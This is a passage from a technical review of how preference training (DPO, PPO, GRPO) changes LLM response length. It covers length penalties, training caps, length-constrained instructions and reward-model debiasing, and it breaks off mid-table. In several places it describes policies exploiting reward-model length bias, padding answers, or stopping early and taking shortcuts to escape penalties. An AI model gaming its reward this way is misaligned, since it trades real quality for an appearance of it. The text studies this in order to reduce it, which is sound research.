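Newer runs confirm that DPO can change length in either direction. In *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO raised the average output of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by 25%, from 6,273 tokens to 7,839. LD-DPO, which gives less weight to a longer answer's extra tokens, limited the average to 7,444.

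*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports the opposite effect on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. DPO cut a basic SFT model's answers from 1,254 tokens to 921 while raising its win rate from 10% to 39%. It shortened an instruction-tuned model's answers only from 580 tokens to 533. A basic SFT model that already writes very long answers benefits more from learning to stop.

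Several teams have since tested Park and colleagues' length penalty against ordinary DPO. The table includes results from Lu and colleagues, who call the method length-normed DPO, and from the 2025 thesis *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*. Each cell gives average tokens and win rate. The ArenaHard win rates are raw, and the others are length-controlled.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | With length penalty |
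|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Tulu 2 13B | 372, 15.0% | 250, 13.4% |
| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, SFT model | 921, 38.5% | 731, 28.7% |
| The same, instruction-tuned model | 533, 54.0% | 524, 55.0% |
| *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, one model | 1,713, 16.0% | 1,801, 17.1% |
| The same, another model | 1,657, 15.1% | 1,521, 16.0% |

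The penalty shortened answers in four of the five tests, and the two largest cuts came with lower win rates. Liu, Bai and colleagues found that it controlled length well for models trained from a basic SFT model but gave weaker length-controlled win rates. The value of α evidently needs adjusting for each model and dataset.

Some developers instead average the log ratios over the tokens of each answer. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes using this version with β at 5, on the grounds that the summed reward partly reflects length. But averaging introduces a new dependence on length. At that β, a 100-token answer needs a total log ratio of 4 to reach an implicit reward of 0.2, and a 200-token answer needs 8, so training has to change the longer answer's probability by a much larger factor.

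The results also depend on tuning. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) compared many training settings and found that averaged DPO produced shorter answers than ordinary DPO at the best settings. But across the best quarter of settings, averaged DPO produced more of the longest answers.

### DPO and reinforcement learning on the same preferences

To compare DPO with PPO fairly, researchers need to use the same starting model and the same preference pairs. Even then, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) points out, DPO trains on fixed answers, while PPO trains on answers the policy generates, so the two runs differ in both the loss and the answers used in training.

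Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on the three datasets from their PPO experiments. The table gives average tokens.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

DPO lengthened answers on every dataset, but by half as much as PPO on WebGPT and about a quarter as much on RLCD. On Stack, both methods were close to the 256-token limit. DPO's implicit reward matched fewer of the labels than PPO's reward model on all three datasets, with the widest gap on Stack (62% compared with 70%), so its smaller length increases don't mean that it had learned more about quality. Different values of β might also have changed which method gave longer answers.

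*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reports average answer lengths of 113 tokens for the SFT model, 109 for PPO and 89 for DPO. PPO and DPO both raised the average reward, DPO by more, so policies could evidently earn a higher reward in this setup without writing longer answers.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting Qwen3 models for a company's internal applications. DPO, which uses no separate reward model, still raised average length from 1,388 tokens to 2,064, and favouring shorter chosen answers made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on the reward model's score alone made the length problem worse, but adding a length penalty and a KL penalty solved it, bringing the average down to 1,220 tokens.

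The same team also changed the reward model while keeping the GRPO procedure fixed. Adding the company's own preference pairs to the general reward model's training data raised the average length of answers to internal requests from 286 to 362 tokens and slightly lowered their scores. On a Russian version of Arena-Hard, the policies trained with the two reward models both averaged 1,261 tokens. The researchers suspect that the new reward model had learned stylistic biases from the company's pairs. If so, those biases affected only requests like those in the added pairs.

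No published study appears to train all four pipelines from one starting model and compare response lengths. The closest is *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compares RLHF, RLAIF, ordinary DPO and online DPO on Reddit summaries. In online DPO, the policy writes two new answers at each training step and an AI judge chooses between them. Human raters preferred the online DPO summary to the other three 58% of the time. The paper also plots the raters' quality scores for summaries of similar length, which guards against a simple preference for longer ones.

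That experiment did not include constitutional AI, and its versions of DPO differed both in who judged the answers and in when the answers were collected. Ordinary DPO used human labels collected in advance, while online DPO used AI labels collected during training. The judge strongly influenced length. When Guo and colleagues told the AI judge to prefer shorter answers, the average response fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and the responses were still better than the SFT model's. Lee and colleagues found almost equal summary lengths under RLHF and RLAIF, but they tested neither DPO nor constitutional AI.

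### Offline and iterative DPO

Iterative DPO labels new answers in every round, so a length-biased reward model can lengthen them repeatedly. *AIPO* (2024) describes length exploitation as a serious problem when developers move from ordinary to iterative DPO. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that after three rounds without a length penalty, answers averaged about three times the length of GPT-4's. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) also reports that answers became much longer than the SFT model's, possibly because of reward model bias, and that a length penalty shortened them.

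Quality can improve as answers get longer. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the length-controlled win rate rose with each round and passed that of an ordinary DPO model in the second. After three rounds, the raw win rate was 30.5% and the length-controlled rate was 24.2%, so longer answers probably accounted for part of the apparent gain.

In the formatting experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one round of iterative DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.2% to 20.7%, close to the 21.4% from ordinary DPO on the full set of prompts. Two more rounds raised it to 33.1%, compared with 28.8% for PPO. Some of that gain may come from the extra bold text and lists, since correcting for length doesn't remove any advantage that formatting has with the judge.

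Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the cleanest comparison of training on old and fresh answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on user prompts with one reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and varied how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model that generated the training answers. In offline DPO, that model kept its original weights. In online DPO, it got new weights after every training step, and in semi-online DPO, it got them after every 5 or 10 steps.

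| Method | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 75.2% |

In the online and semi-online runs, answers generally grew longer during training, which the researchers attribute to the reward model's length bias. To limit the effect, they chose the final version of each policy by its length-adjusted reward. Online DPO and GRPO gave broadly similar results, and training on fresh answers made much more difference than the choice between the two losses.

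More recent methods can use fresh answers without such growth. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers from iterative methods reached 2,400 to 3,300 tokens by the third round, while the methods' length-controlled win rates stalled. Answers from a reinforcement learning method using the same kind of preference model stayed near 1,600 tokens. This method splits the preference score into several dimensions, rescales them so that none dominates, and reduces the weight of any that starts to grow. The paper links the iterative methods' longer answers to the evaluation judge's bias towards length, but those methods trained against the preference model, so a bias in that model is the more direct explanation. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) adds a length penalty like Park and colleagues' to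 online DPO, and reports the best length-controlled win rate when it also corrects for bad labels and over-optimisation.

With a different reward, online DPO can make answers too short. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on math problems, rewarding correct final answers. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more likely to be correct, so they were often chosen as the preferred answers. In unstable runs, solutions shrank until the policy performed badly. Updating the reference model along with the policy reduced this risk. In stable runs, solutions gradually grew longer.

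## Rewards and training schedules that shorten responses

In those unstable runs, solutions became shorter even though the developers weren't trying to shorten them. Developers who want shorter responses can add a length term to the reward or arrange the training stages so that long responses no longer earn higher rewards. Either approach can also teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem.

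Most of the research is on reasoning models that solve math problems, where a verifiable reward makes a loss of accuracy easy to see. Unless stated otherwise, token counts for these models include the reasoning and the final answer.

### A short wrong answer against a long right one

Suppose the task reward R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a policy writes a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and a right answer of 7,000. The table shows both answers' scores under seven length terms. Length ℓ is in thousands of tokens, and the strengths of the terms are illustrative.

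| Length term | Reward | Short wrong answer | Long right answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge per token | R − 0.2ℓ | −0.2 | −0.4 | Wrong |
| Target length of 1,000 | R − 0.2 × \|ℓ − 1\| | 0 | −0.2 | Wrong |
| Penalty above a threshold | R − p, where p rises from 0 at 4,000 tokens to 1 at 8,000 and stays there | 0 | 0.25 | Right |
| Charge on right answers only | 1 − 0.2ℓ if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | −0.4 | Wrong |
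| Brevity bonus on right answers only | 1 + 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/8) if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | 1.04 | Right |
| Hard budget of 4,000 | 1 if right and within budget, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Discount | R × 0.9^ℓ | 0 | 0.48 | Right |

If a right answer earns one point and is 6,000 tokens longer than a wrong answer that earns none, a fixed penalty per token makes the wrong answer score higher once the penalty exceeds a sixth of a point per thousand tokens. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may then stop early to limit the penalty instead of solving the problem. The penalty must be large enough to shorten responses without outweighing the reward for being right, and problems differ so much in length that one value may not suit them all. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) sets the penalty to α × L/L_max, where L is the response length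 and L_max is the maximum length allowed. The penalty never exceeds α, so if α is below 1, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

A target length can do the same damage as a fixed penalty, depending on the target. With a target of 4,000 tokens, though, both answers would miss by 3,000 and the right one would score a full point higher. The threshold penalty in the table follows DAPO's form. It is capped at 1, so a right answer can at worst tie with a wrong one.

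*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the usual length penalty on right answers, which gives a right answer of length ℓ a reward of 1 − γℓ and a wrong answer 0. Exempting wrong answers from the penalty makes it easier for one to outscore a right answer. Suppose the penalty is 0.15 per thousand tokens, the right answer has 7,000 tokens and the wrong one has 1,000. If the penalty applies to both, the right answer still ranks first, with −0.05 against −0.15. If it applies only to right answers, the wrong answer ranks first, with 0 against −0.05. Developers therefore have to keep γ small enough that no right answer falls below zero, or reward brevity with a bonus, which never takes a right answer below 1.

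A discount multiplies the reward by a constant factor for each token, so a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. The group-relative rescaling described earlier doesn't reward short wrong answers either.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the report on a small open model, combines several of these ideas. Each problem's length budget is the median length of the correct responses that earlier versions of the model gave. The reward penalizes only tokens above the budget, and the developers keep the maximum penalty below 1 so that a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

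### Groups in which every answer is wrong

A reward can rank this pair correctly and still push the policy towards short wrong answers, because GRPO also trains on groups that contain no right answer. Suppose a group has two wrong answers, of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Without a length term, both score 0, so their advantages are zero and they provide no training signal. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, they score −0.01 and −0.03, and after GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the spread, their advantages are 1 and −1. A penalty twenty times larger gives the same advantages. On a problem that the policy can't solve, even a tiny penalty therefore pushes it towards shorter wrong answers as strongly as a large one would.

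The reward for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, illustrates the problem. It adds

0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

to the score of a right answer, where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A wrong answer gets the same term, but never more than zero. In the example pair, the right answer scores 0.5 and the wrong one 0. In a group of wrong answers, however, those in the longer half of the range still score below the rest. When the researchers behind *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tried this reward, training collapsed, and they blamed the length term's independence from success.

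In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation directly. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics for 1,200 steps, using GRPO with groups of 16. In every run, they gave right answers a brevity bonus of up to 0.3, and they varied β, here the weight of a length term on wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

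| Training step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with β above zero collapsed, including one at 0.05, but so did one of the two runs with β at zero. This is weak evidence about β, because even if β had no effect, the one run that didn't collapse would have β at zero 40% of the time. The researchers also compared 11 reward designs and report that continuous penalties on wrong answers consistently led to collapse, while penalties on right answers only, or with a simple cut-off, were largely stable.

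The printed formula also contradicts the analysis. It subtracts β(1 − ℓ/L) from the reward for a wrong answer, where ℓ is the answer's length and L is the token limit, so the shortest wrong answers lose the most. The analysis assumes a penalty that rises with length. If the runs used the printed formula, something other than that penalty caused the collapse.

Advantages stay bounded even when all the wrong answers have nearly the same length, contrary to the paper's argument that they can grow without limit. In a group of two they are always 1 and −1, and in a group of 16 none can exceed about 3.9. But the effect of a single token of difference does grow as the lengths get closer, so a gap of ten tokens can count as much as a gap of a thousand.

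The same thing happens among right answers under a brevity bonus, which may be how the second β = 0 run collapsed. The paper's own method, ACOER, compares each right answer with a moving average of recent right answers and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. On MATH-500, it cut tokens by 62% with accuracy comparable to the starting model's.

### How much accuracy shortening costs

Lee, Lee and colleagues report 30 checkpoints from their five runs. Sorted by length instead of by reward, they form a fairly clean pattern.

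| Average tokens | Checkpoints | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2,500 | 14 | 86.2% to 89.2% |
| 1,800 to 2,300 | 3 | 82.8% to 84.4% |
| About 1,600 | 2 | 76.0% and 80.6% |
| Under 1,500 | 11 | 55.8% to 67.8% |

This model's responses could be cut by half with almost no loss of accuracy. Below about 2,000 tokens, further cuts came with a large loss of accuracy under every reward setting. This doesn't prove that short responses caused the errors, since a policy that is deteriorating for other reasons may also write less.

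Average length alone is also not enough to judge a method. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compared a hard budget with a penalty on correct answers based on their length relative to their group. After 800 steps, accuracy and average tokens were as follows:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 41.0%, 12,885 | 87.2%, 5,788 |
| Budget of 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 | 87.6%, 2,918 |
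| Budget of 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 | 86.5%, 1,438 |
| Group-relative penalty, weak | 41.4%, 9,544 | 76.0%, 1,349 |
| Group-relative penalty, strong | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |

The budgets lowered accuracy on the hard competition problems of AIME, where solutions need the space, but barely lowered it on the easier MATH500. The group-relative penalty did the reverse. On easy problems, most groups probably contain only correct answers, so only length distinguishes them and training keeps favouring shorter ones. On MATH500, the 4,000-token budget and the weak penalty led to similar average lengths, but their accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points.

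Some tasks need very few tokens. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on a story task with only two possible answers. A length penalty of at most 0.5 cut the average response from 115 tokens to 17, and the score rose from 88.7 to 91.9. The researchers expect such a penalty to be harder to balance in long-form writing.

Shortening responses can reduce accuracy in chat training too. In the GRPO runs by Lamparth and colleagues, described earlier, a fixed penalty shortened answers by about a sixth. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for written answers to factual questions, fell as the penalty rose. Without the penalty, accuracy stayed at its starting level, so the reward model alone didn't cause the drop. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a benchmark of that kind could miss the loss.

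### The length of the supervised examples

Reinforcement learning starts from the response lengths that the SFT model produces. One simple way to lower this starting point is to sample several solutions to each problem and keep the shortest correct one as the training example. Developers can also remove faulty text, as Nvidia did for *Nemotron 3 Nano* when it discarded reasoning that kept repeating the same phrases, which it regarded as a sign of poor quality. Such filtering also stops a model from learning to pad its reasoning with repetition.

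RLHF can shorten responses that are long after supervised training. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports average response lengths on three tests after supervised training, after RLHF with reasoning switched on, and after a further round of RLHF with reasoning switched off. On one test, the average fell from 19,545 tokens to 13,791 and then to 7,915. On the other two, it fell by about 35% in the first round and by a further 10% in the second. The per-problem budgets came only in a later stage of reinforcement learning, so RLHF evidently made these responses much shorter. Most of the chat runs described earlier did not show this effect, perhaps because supervised training had not left their responses as long.

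The order of training stages also affects which reward influences response length last. Nvidia ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on *Nemotron 3 Nano* twice, once straight after supervised training and again after RLHF, so the second run could still change the response lengths that RLHF had produced.

### Caps that fall or rise

Every training run has a cap on generation length. In mathematics, a response that hits the cap before stating its answer gets no reward, so the cap works as a length penalty even if the reward has no length term. But a reward model can give a truncated answer a high score, which may be why the WebGPT policy trained by Singhal and colleagues didn't learn to stop within its training cap.

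ThinkPrune, a method from 2025, rewards a response only if it is correct and within a token budget, which is lowered in steps during training (*Efficient Reasoning Models*, 2025). Starting with a generous budget lets the policy find correct solutions before it has to shorten them. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) distinguishes this approach from one that lets the model write freely and then trains only on responses below a length threshold. Long responses have no effect on the policy under that approach, whereas ThinkPrune gives them no reward, just as it does wrong answers.

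Caps can also rise during training, as in FastCuRL, which *S-GRPO* (2025) cites as related work and which gradually extends the context. A low cap early on saves computation and favours problems with short solutions, and a higher cap later allows for harder problems. Falling and rising caps could leave the same model with different response lengths, but a fair test would have to match the total computation and the final cap.

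Caps also make it harder to judge length penalties. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that researchers often train under a shorter cap than the one used to train their starting model. The shorter cap may itself shorten responses, so it could account for part of the reduction that researchers credit to a length reward. The paper adds that length often rises early in training and falls later, even without a new penalty. The same reward could therefore seem more or less effective depending on when training stops. To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers need a control run with the same cap and number of steps but no length term.

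### Penalties that wait for accuracy

A policy that gets few answers right has little to gain from brevity, and a length penalty at that stage may stop it from exploring longer solutions that work. Several methods therefore tie the penalty to accuracy. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), ASRR penalises length only after the model reaches a target accuracy. Short-RL applies the penalty only to correct answers and can switch it off when accuracy drops within a batch.

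*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) introduces A-DLP, which continuously adjusts the length penalty, strengthening it while accuracy holds up and weakening it when shortening goes too far. On mathematics benchmarks, A-DLP cut tokens by more than half with comparable accuracy, while the same kind of penalty at a fixed strength led to collapse. *LEASH* (2026) adjusts the penalty according to length instead, strengthening it when responses exceed a target and weakening it when they are shorter. It reports 60% shorter reasoning with competitive performance on mathematics, coding and instruction following, using models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Because the adjustment depends on length, accuracy can fall without changing the penalty, so the choice of target matters more than in A-DLP.

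The comparison in *Thinking Fast and Right* comes closest of these to testing timing, but it doesn't separate the effect of a later penalty from that of a weaker one. An adaptive penalty may avoid collapse only because it is weaker overall. A direct test would apply the same penalty for the same number of steps, at the start of one run and at the end of another, and compare accuracy at equal length. Waiting for accuracy before penalizing length is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is uncertain.

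### Hidden reasoning and the visible answer

A penalty on total tokens doesn't determine whether a model shortens its reasoning or its answer. If a model writes 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, it can cut the total by 60% by removing 1,980 reasoning tokens and leave the answer unchanged. The user then waits less and the operator pays less, but the answer takes just as long to read. The headline savings in these studies are mostly cuts to reasoning tokens.

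Shortening a model's reasoning need not shorten its answer, and vice versa. In the supervised data for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia cut off the reasoning at various points in a random 3% of examples and followed it with the original answer. It removed the reasoning altogether in another 10%, so the model learned to write a full answer after little or no reasoning. During RLHF, the reasoning grew although the judge read only the answer, and Nvidia gave the two parts separate brevity bonuses.

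Training a model on direct answers may also shorten its reasoning. The second round of RLHF for Nanbeige4.2-3B trained the model with reasoning off, but its average lengths on the three tests were still between 7,915 and 15,182 tokens, which suggests that the tests were run with reasoning on. If so, this training shortened the reasoning too.

Training a model to reason more briefly can also change how it works. The LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl* describes GRPO runs with a length penalty on two models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models became more inclined to take shortcuts. In a separate test with hints planted in the questions, their reasoning also reflected more faithfully how they reached the answer, in proportion to how much shorter it became. The post doesn't explain why.

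Developers can also make the amount of reasoning adjustable. *Stop Overthinking* (2025) describes L1, which adds instructions of the form "Think for N tokens" to the training prompts and rewards the model for using close to N tokens. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* pairs prompts for long, moderate and short reasoning with different penalties during training, so that afterwards the prompt alone determines the length.

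### Letting the user set the length

The same idea works for the visible answer. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues argue in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2025) that many requests have no single right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages. If the prompt states a limit, a judge no longer has to guess how long the answer should be.

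Their method, LIFT, creates new preference pairs from ordinary ones by adding a length limit to the prompt. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 words and the rejected one has 120. In one new pair, the prompt asks for at most 210 words. Both answers comply, so the label stays the same. In another, the limit is a random number between 120 and 200, say 150. The longer answer breaks this limit, so the shorter one becomes the chosen answer. If the shorter answer was already the chosen one, it stays chosen under both limits. The researchers then train with DPO on the old and new pairs together.

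*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), an earlier and longer version of the paper, reports that 2,977 of 3,200 human-ranked pairs differed enough in length to use, and that the longer answer was chosen in 64% of those. In the pairs with limits, the rule selects the shorter answer in 68%. The model is trained on both preferences, and the limit in the prompt determines which one applies.

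To test the method, the researchers added length limits to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models of the time, and any answer over the limit lost automatically. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of the prompts and Claude 3 Opus on 37%. The table compares ordinary DPO with LIFT.

| Starting model | Over the limit, DPO | Over the limit, LIFT | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, LIFT |
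|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, pretrained | 65.8% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 15.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 58.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 25.6% |

Park and colleagues' length penalty reduced the pretrained Llama 2 model's violation rate only to 45.0%. The penalty makes answers shorter in general but doesn't train the model to follow the word limit in the prompt. When the limits were cut to a tenth of their original length, the model trained with ordinary DPO broke nearly all of them, while the LIFT model broke fewer than 10%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, LIFT reduced violations while raising the average answer length from 143 words to 161, so the model evidently used more of the length it was allowed.

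When the prompt set no length limit, LIFT produced longer answers than ordinary DPO for both Llama 2 models and shorter ones for both Llama 3 models. The researchers report no loss of quality on these prompts, although the length-controlled win rate of the Llama 2 chat model fell from 23.3% to 20.5%. If a user doesn't state a length, the answer's length therefore still depends on the developer's choice.

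A response can obey a length limit without being useful. Given a 20-word limit and a request for help with handwriting, a LIFT model replied, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!", which contains no advice. With a 40-word limit, it used 31 words to suggest regular practice, better posture and a light box. With no limit, it wrote 456 words.

Newer models still have trouble with stated lengths. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked for a particular length often wrote far too little, stopped early or refused, especially when asked for something like a 10,000-word novel. Reasoning models did best, ahead of models specialised for long texts. LIFT's main experiments train only on upper limits, which a model can satisfy by stopping early, so they would not by themselves teach it to reach a requested length.

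## Attempts to remove length bias and their side effects

Removing the length bias from a reward model is a better test of whether that bias causes verbosity than rewarding brevity, which shortens answers whatever made them long. If the bias is the cause, a policy trained on the corrected reward should write shorter answers. Those answers should be no worse if the lost tokens were padding. Bias fitting, described earlier, gave results of this kind. Several other methods try to separate length from quality, and some have had side effects.

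### A small model to absorb the length signal

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trains two reward models together but uses only the main one for the reward during PPO. The main model has 7 billion parameters. The other has 560 million, a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input. The noise should obscure an answer's meaning while leaving its length visible. Training multiplies the two models' scores and fits the product to the human choices.

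In the earlier 55% example, the odds of choosing the longer answer are 1.22 to 1. If the small model gives the longer answer those odds, the product fits the labels when the main model gives even odds, so training doesn't push the main model to learn the preference. But the product would fit just as well if the main model learned the preference and the small one didn't. Because the loss is the same in both cases, the method relies on the small model's size, learning rate and noisy input to make that model learn length first.

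The table gives average answer lengths for policies built on three models, with prompts from two datasets. The paper doesn't state the unit, but some averages exceed the 512-token cap on answers, so the lengths are probably in characters.

| Prompts and model | Before PPO | PPO, ordinary reward | PPO, main model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| HH-RLHF, LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
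| HH-RLHF, Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |
| rm-static, BLOOMZ | 494 | 517 | 501 |
| rm-static, LLaMA | 473 | 513 | 489 |
| rm-static, Alpaca | 532 | 721 | 617 |

The correction removed 50% to 70% of the growth in every row, although only the Alpaca policies had grown much. Human raters preferred the corrected Alpaca policy to the ordinary one by 57% to 43%, counting ties as half a win, in a sample the researchers call limited. These results fit the prediction, but the correction was incomplete. Some of the remaining growth may come from bias that the method missed, since the correlation between reward and length fell by only 16% to 24%.

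The researchers also trained an Alpaca policy on the small model's reward alone. On HH-RLHF, its answers had an average length of 684, almost as long as under the ordinary reward. A separate reward model based on GPT-J scored them at 0.148, below the starting model's 0.191, while the ordinary PPO policy scored 0.241 and the corrected one 0.221. By this measure, training on the small model's reward made answers longer but not better. The correction may also have reduced quality slightly, because four of the five reward models in the evaluation scored the corrected policy slightly below the ordinary one.

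The small model, which was meant to capture only length, probably learned more than that. In the paper's tests with BLOOMZ, it matched about 66.7% of human choices, compared with 67.5% for the main model. Zhao and colleagues found that people chose the longer answer in about 58% of HH-RLHF pairs, so a model that relied only on length should have scored close to 58%.

### Two outputs from one reward model

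Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put the separation inside a single reward model. It has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, which share everything except the final layer. The sum of the two outputs has to predict the human choices, through the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second term in the loss is

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

where corr is the correlation across a batch of answers. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score follows length perfectly. A third term pushes the two outputs to read different directions in the model's internal representation, and a constraint on the weights rules out the trivial solution in which the quality output is always zero. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output.

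The researchers started from Vicuna 7B, a 2023 chat model, and trained this reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. A rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The near-zero correlation overstates the change. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The ordinary reward model matched their choice in 86.8% of those pairs and 39.3% of the rest, while ODIN matched it in 82.4% and 45.4%. If ties are rare, the ordinary model therefore scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of all pairs, and ODIN still did so in about 73%.

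Both results are possible because a batch mixes prompts, which can distort the correlation. A reward model can lower the correlation by subtracting a few points from every answer to prompts that call for long answers, without changing how it ranks answers to the same prompt. Some of ODIN's improvement may come from this, although the drop from 78% to 73% suggests that part of it is real.

Chen and colleagues trained policies under many settings, plotted each policy's score from a GPT-4 judge against its average length, and compared the best scores at each length. ODIN did better than the ordinary reward model at every average length above 210 tokens, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that has no value model. It did so even though the ordinary reward model was tested over a wider range of settings, including capped rewards and a length penalty. Eight college students also compared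 answers from policies of similar average length and preferred ODIN's, by a wider margin at greater lengths.

These comparisons are good evidence that ODIN's reward leads to better answers of a given length. They are weaker evidence on whether removing the bias keeps answers from getting longer, since the researchers matched the policies by length. The starting model averaged 220 tokens, and the ODIN policies in the benchmark tests averaged 230, 245 and 260, so answers could still get longer under a reward with almost no overall correlation with length.

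The same experiments help explain why developers looked for a fix in the reward model. With the ordinary reward, a larger β limited growth in length but lowered the judge's scores. A tighter limit on each PPO update raised the best scores by around 2.5 points. Capping the reward helped at some thresholds, but a low cap stopped the policy from learning. The researchers found no simple rule for combining these settings.

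### Changing what the comparisons teach

Both methods keep the original pairs and rely on the loss to separate the effect of length from the rest of the preference. Developers can instead build pairs in which length can't stand in for quality. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses counterfactual data augmentation, which adds pairs that vary length and content separately. For example, a 100-token answer that names the right tax form can be paired with a 200-token version that has the same content, and with a 100-token version that names the wrong form. Any difference in reward within the first pair must come from length or wording, and the reward model can distinguish the answers in the second pair only by content.

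The balancing that Singhal and colleagues tried doesn't separate length from content, because the two still vary together within each pair. Counterfactual pairs have the same weakness as the rewriting tests described earlier. If the longer version also corrects an error or adds an example, the reward model will learn to ignore that improvement.

*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents response-conditioned modelling, which compares the same answer under prompts that ask for different lengths. For example, a 150-word answer should score higher when the prompt sets a limit of 200 words than when it sets a limit of 100. The text is identical, so its length alone can't explain the difference, and the reward model has to check the length against the instruction. LIFT also adds length limits to prompts, but it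 compares two different answers under each limit. Neither kind of comparison shows how long an answer should be when the prompt sets no limit.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) regularises the reward model by training it to keep its predictions the same when a feature that shouldn't matter changes. Applying this to length requires deciding that length doesn't matter, though for some questions it does.

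Lamparth and colleagues report that, in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), balancing the data and using two outputs both weakened the link between reward and length but lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. By ODIN's own figures, its accuracy on such prompts fell less sharply, from 86.8% to 82.4%.

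Adaptive mitigation keeps some reward for length when a query needs a detailed answer and removes it otherwise. Extra words would then earn no reward in a response that gives a filing date, but they still could in one that gives filing instructions. This depends on judging each query correctly, because treating a factual question as one that needs detail restores the bias for that question.

### A shorter model that knew less

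Most of these studies check whether answers get shorter and whether a judge approves of them. Lamparth and colleagues looked for other changes in the GRPO runs described earlier, which trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a length penalty. They used prompts from UltraFeedback, trained for 600 steps with groups of four answers, and capped answers at 256 tokens.

The researchers then tested each policy on 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA. The model had to write an answer and state the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answer against the reference. The table compares the averages over four runs with the model's results before training. Penalties are in points of reward per 100 tokens.

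| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
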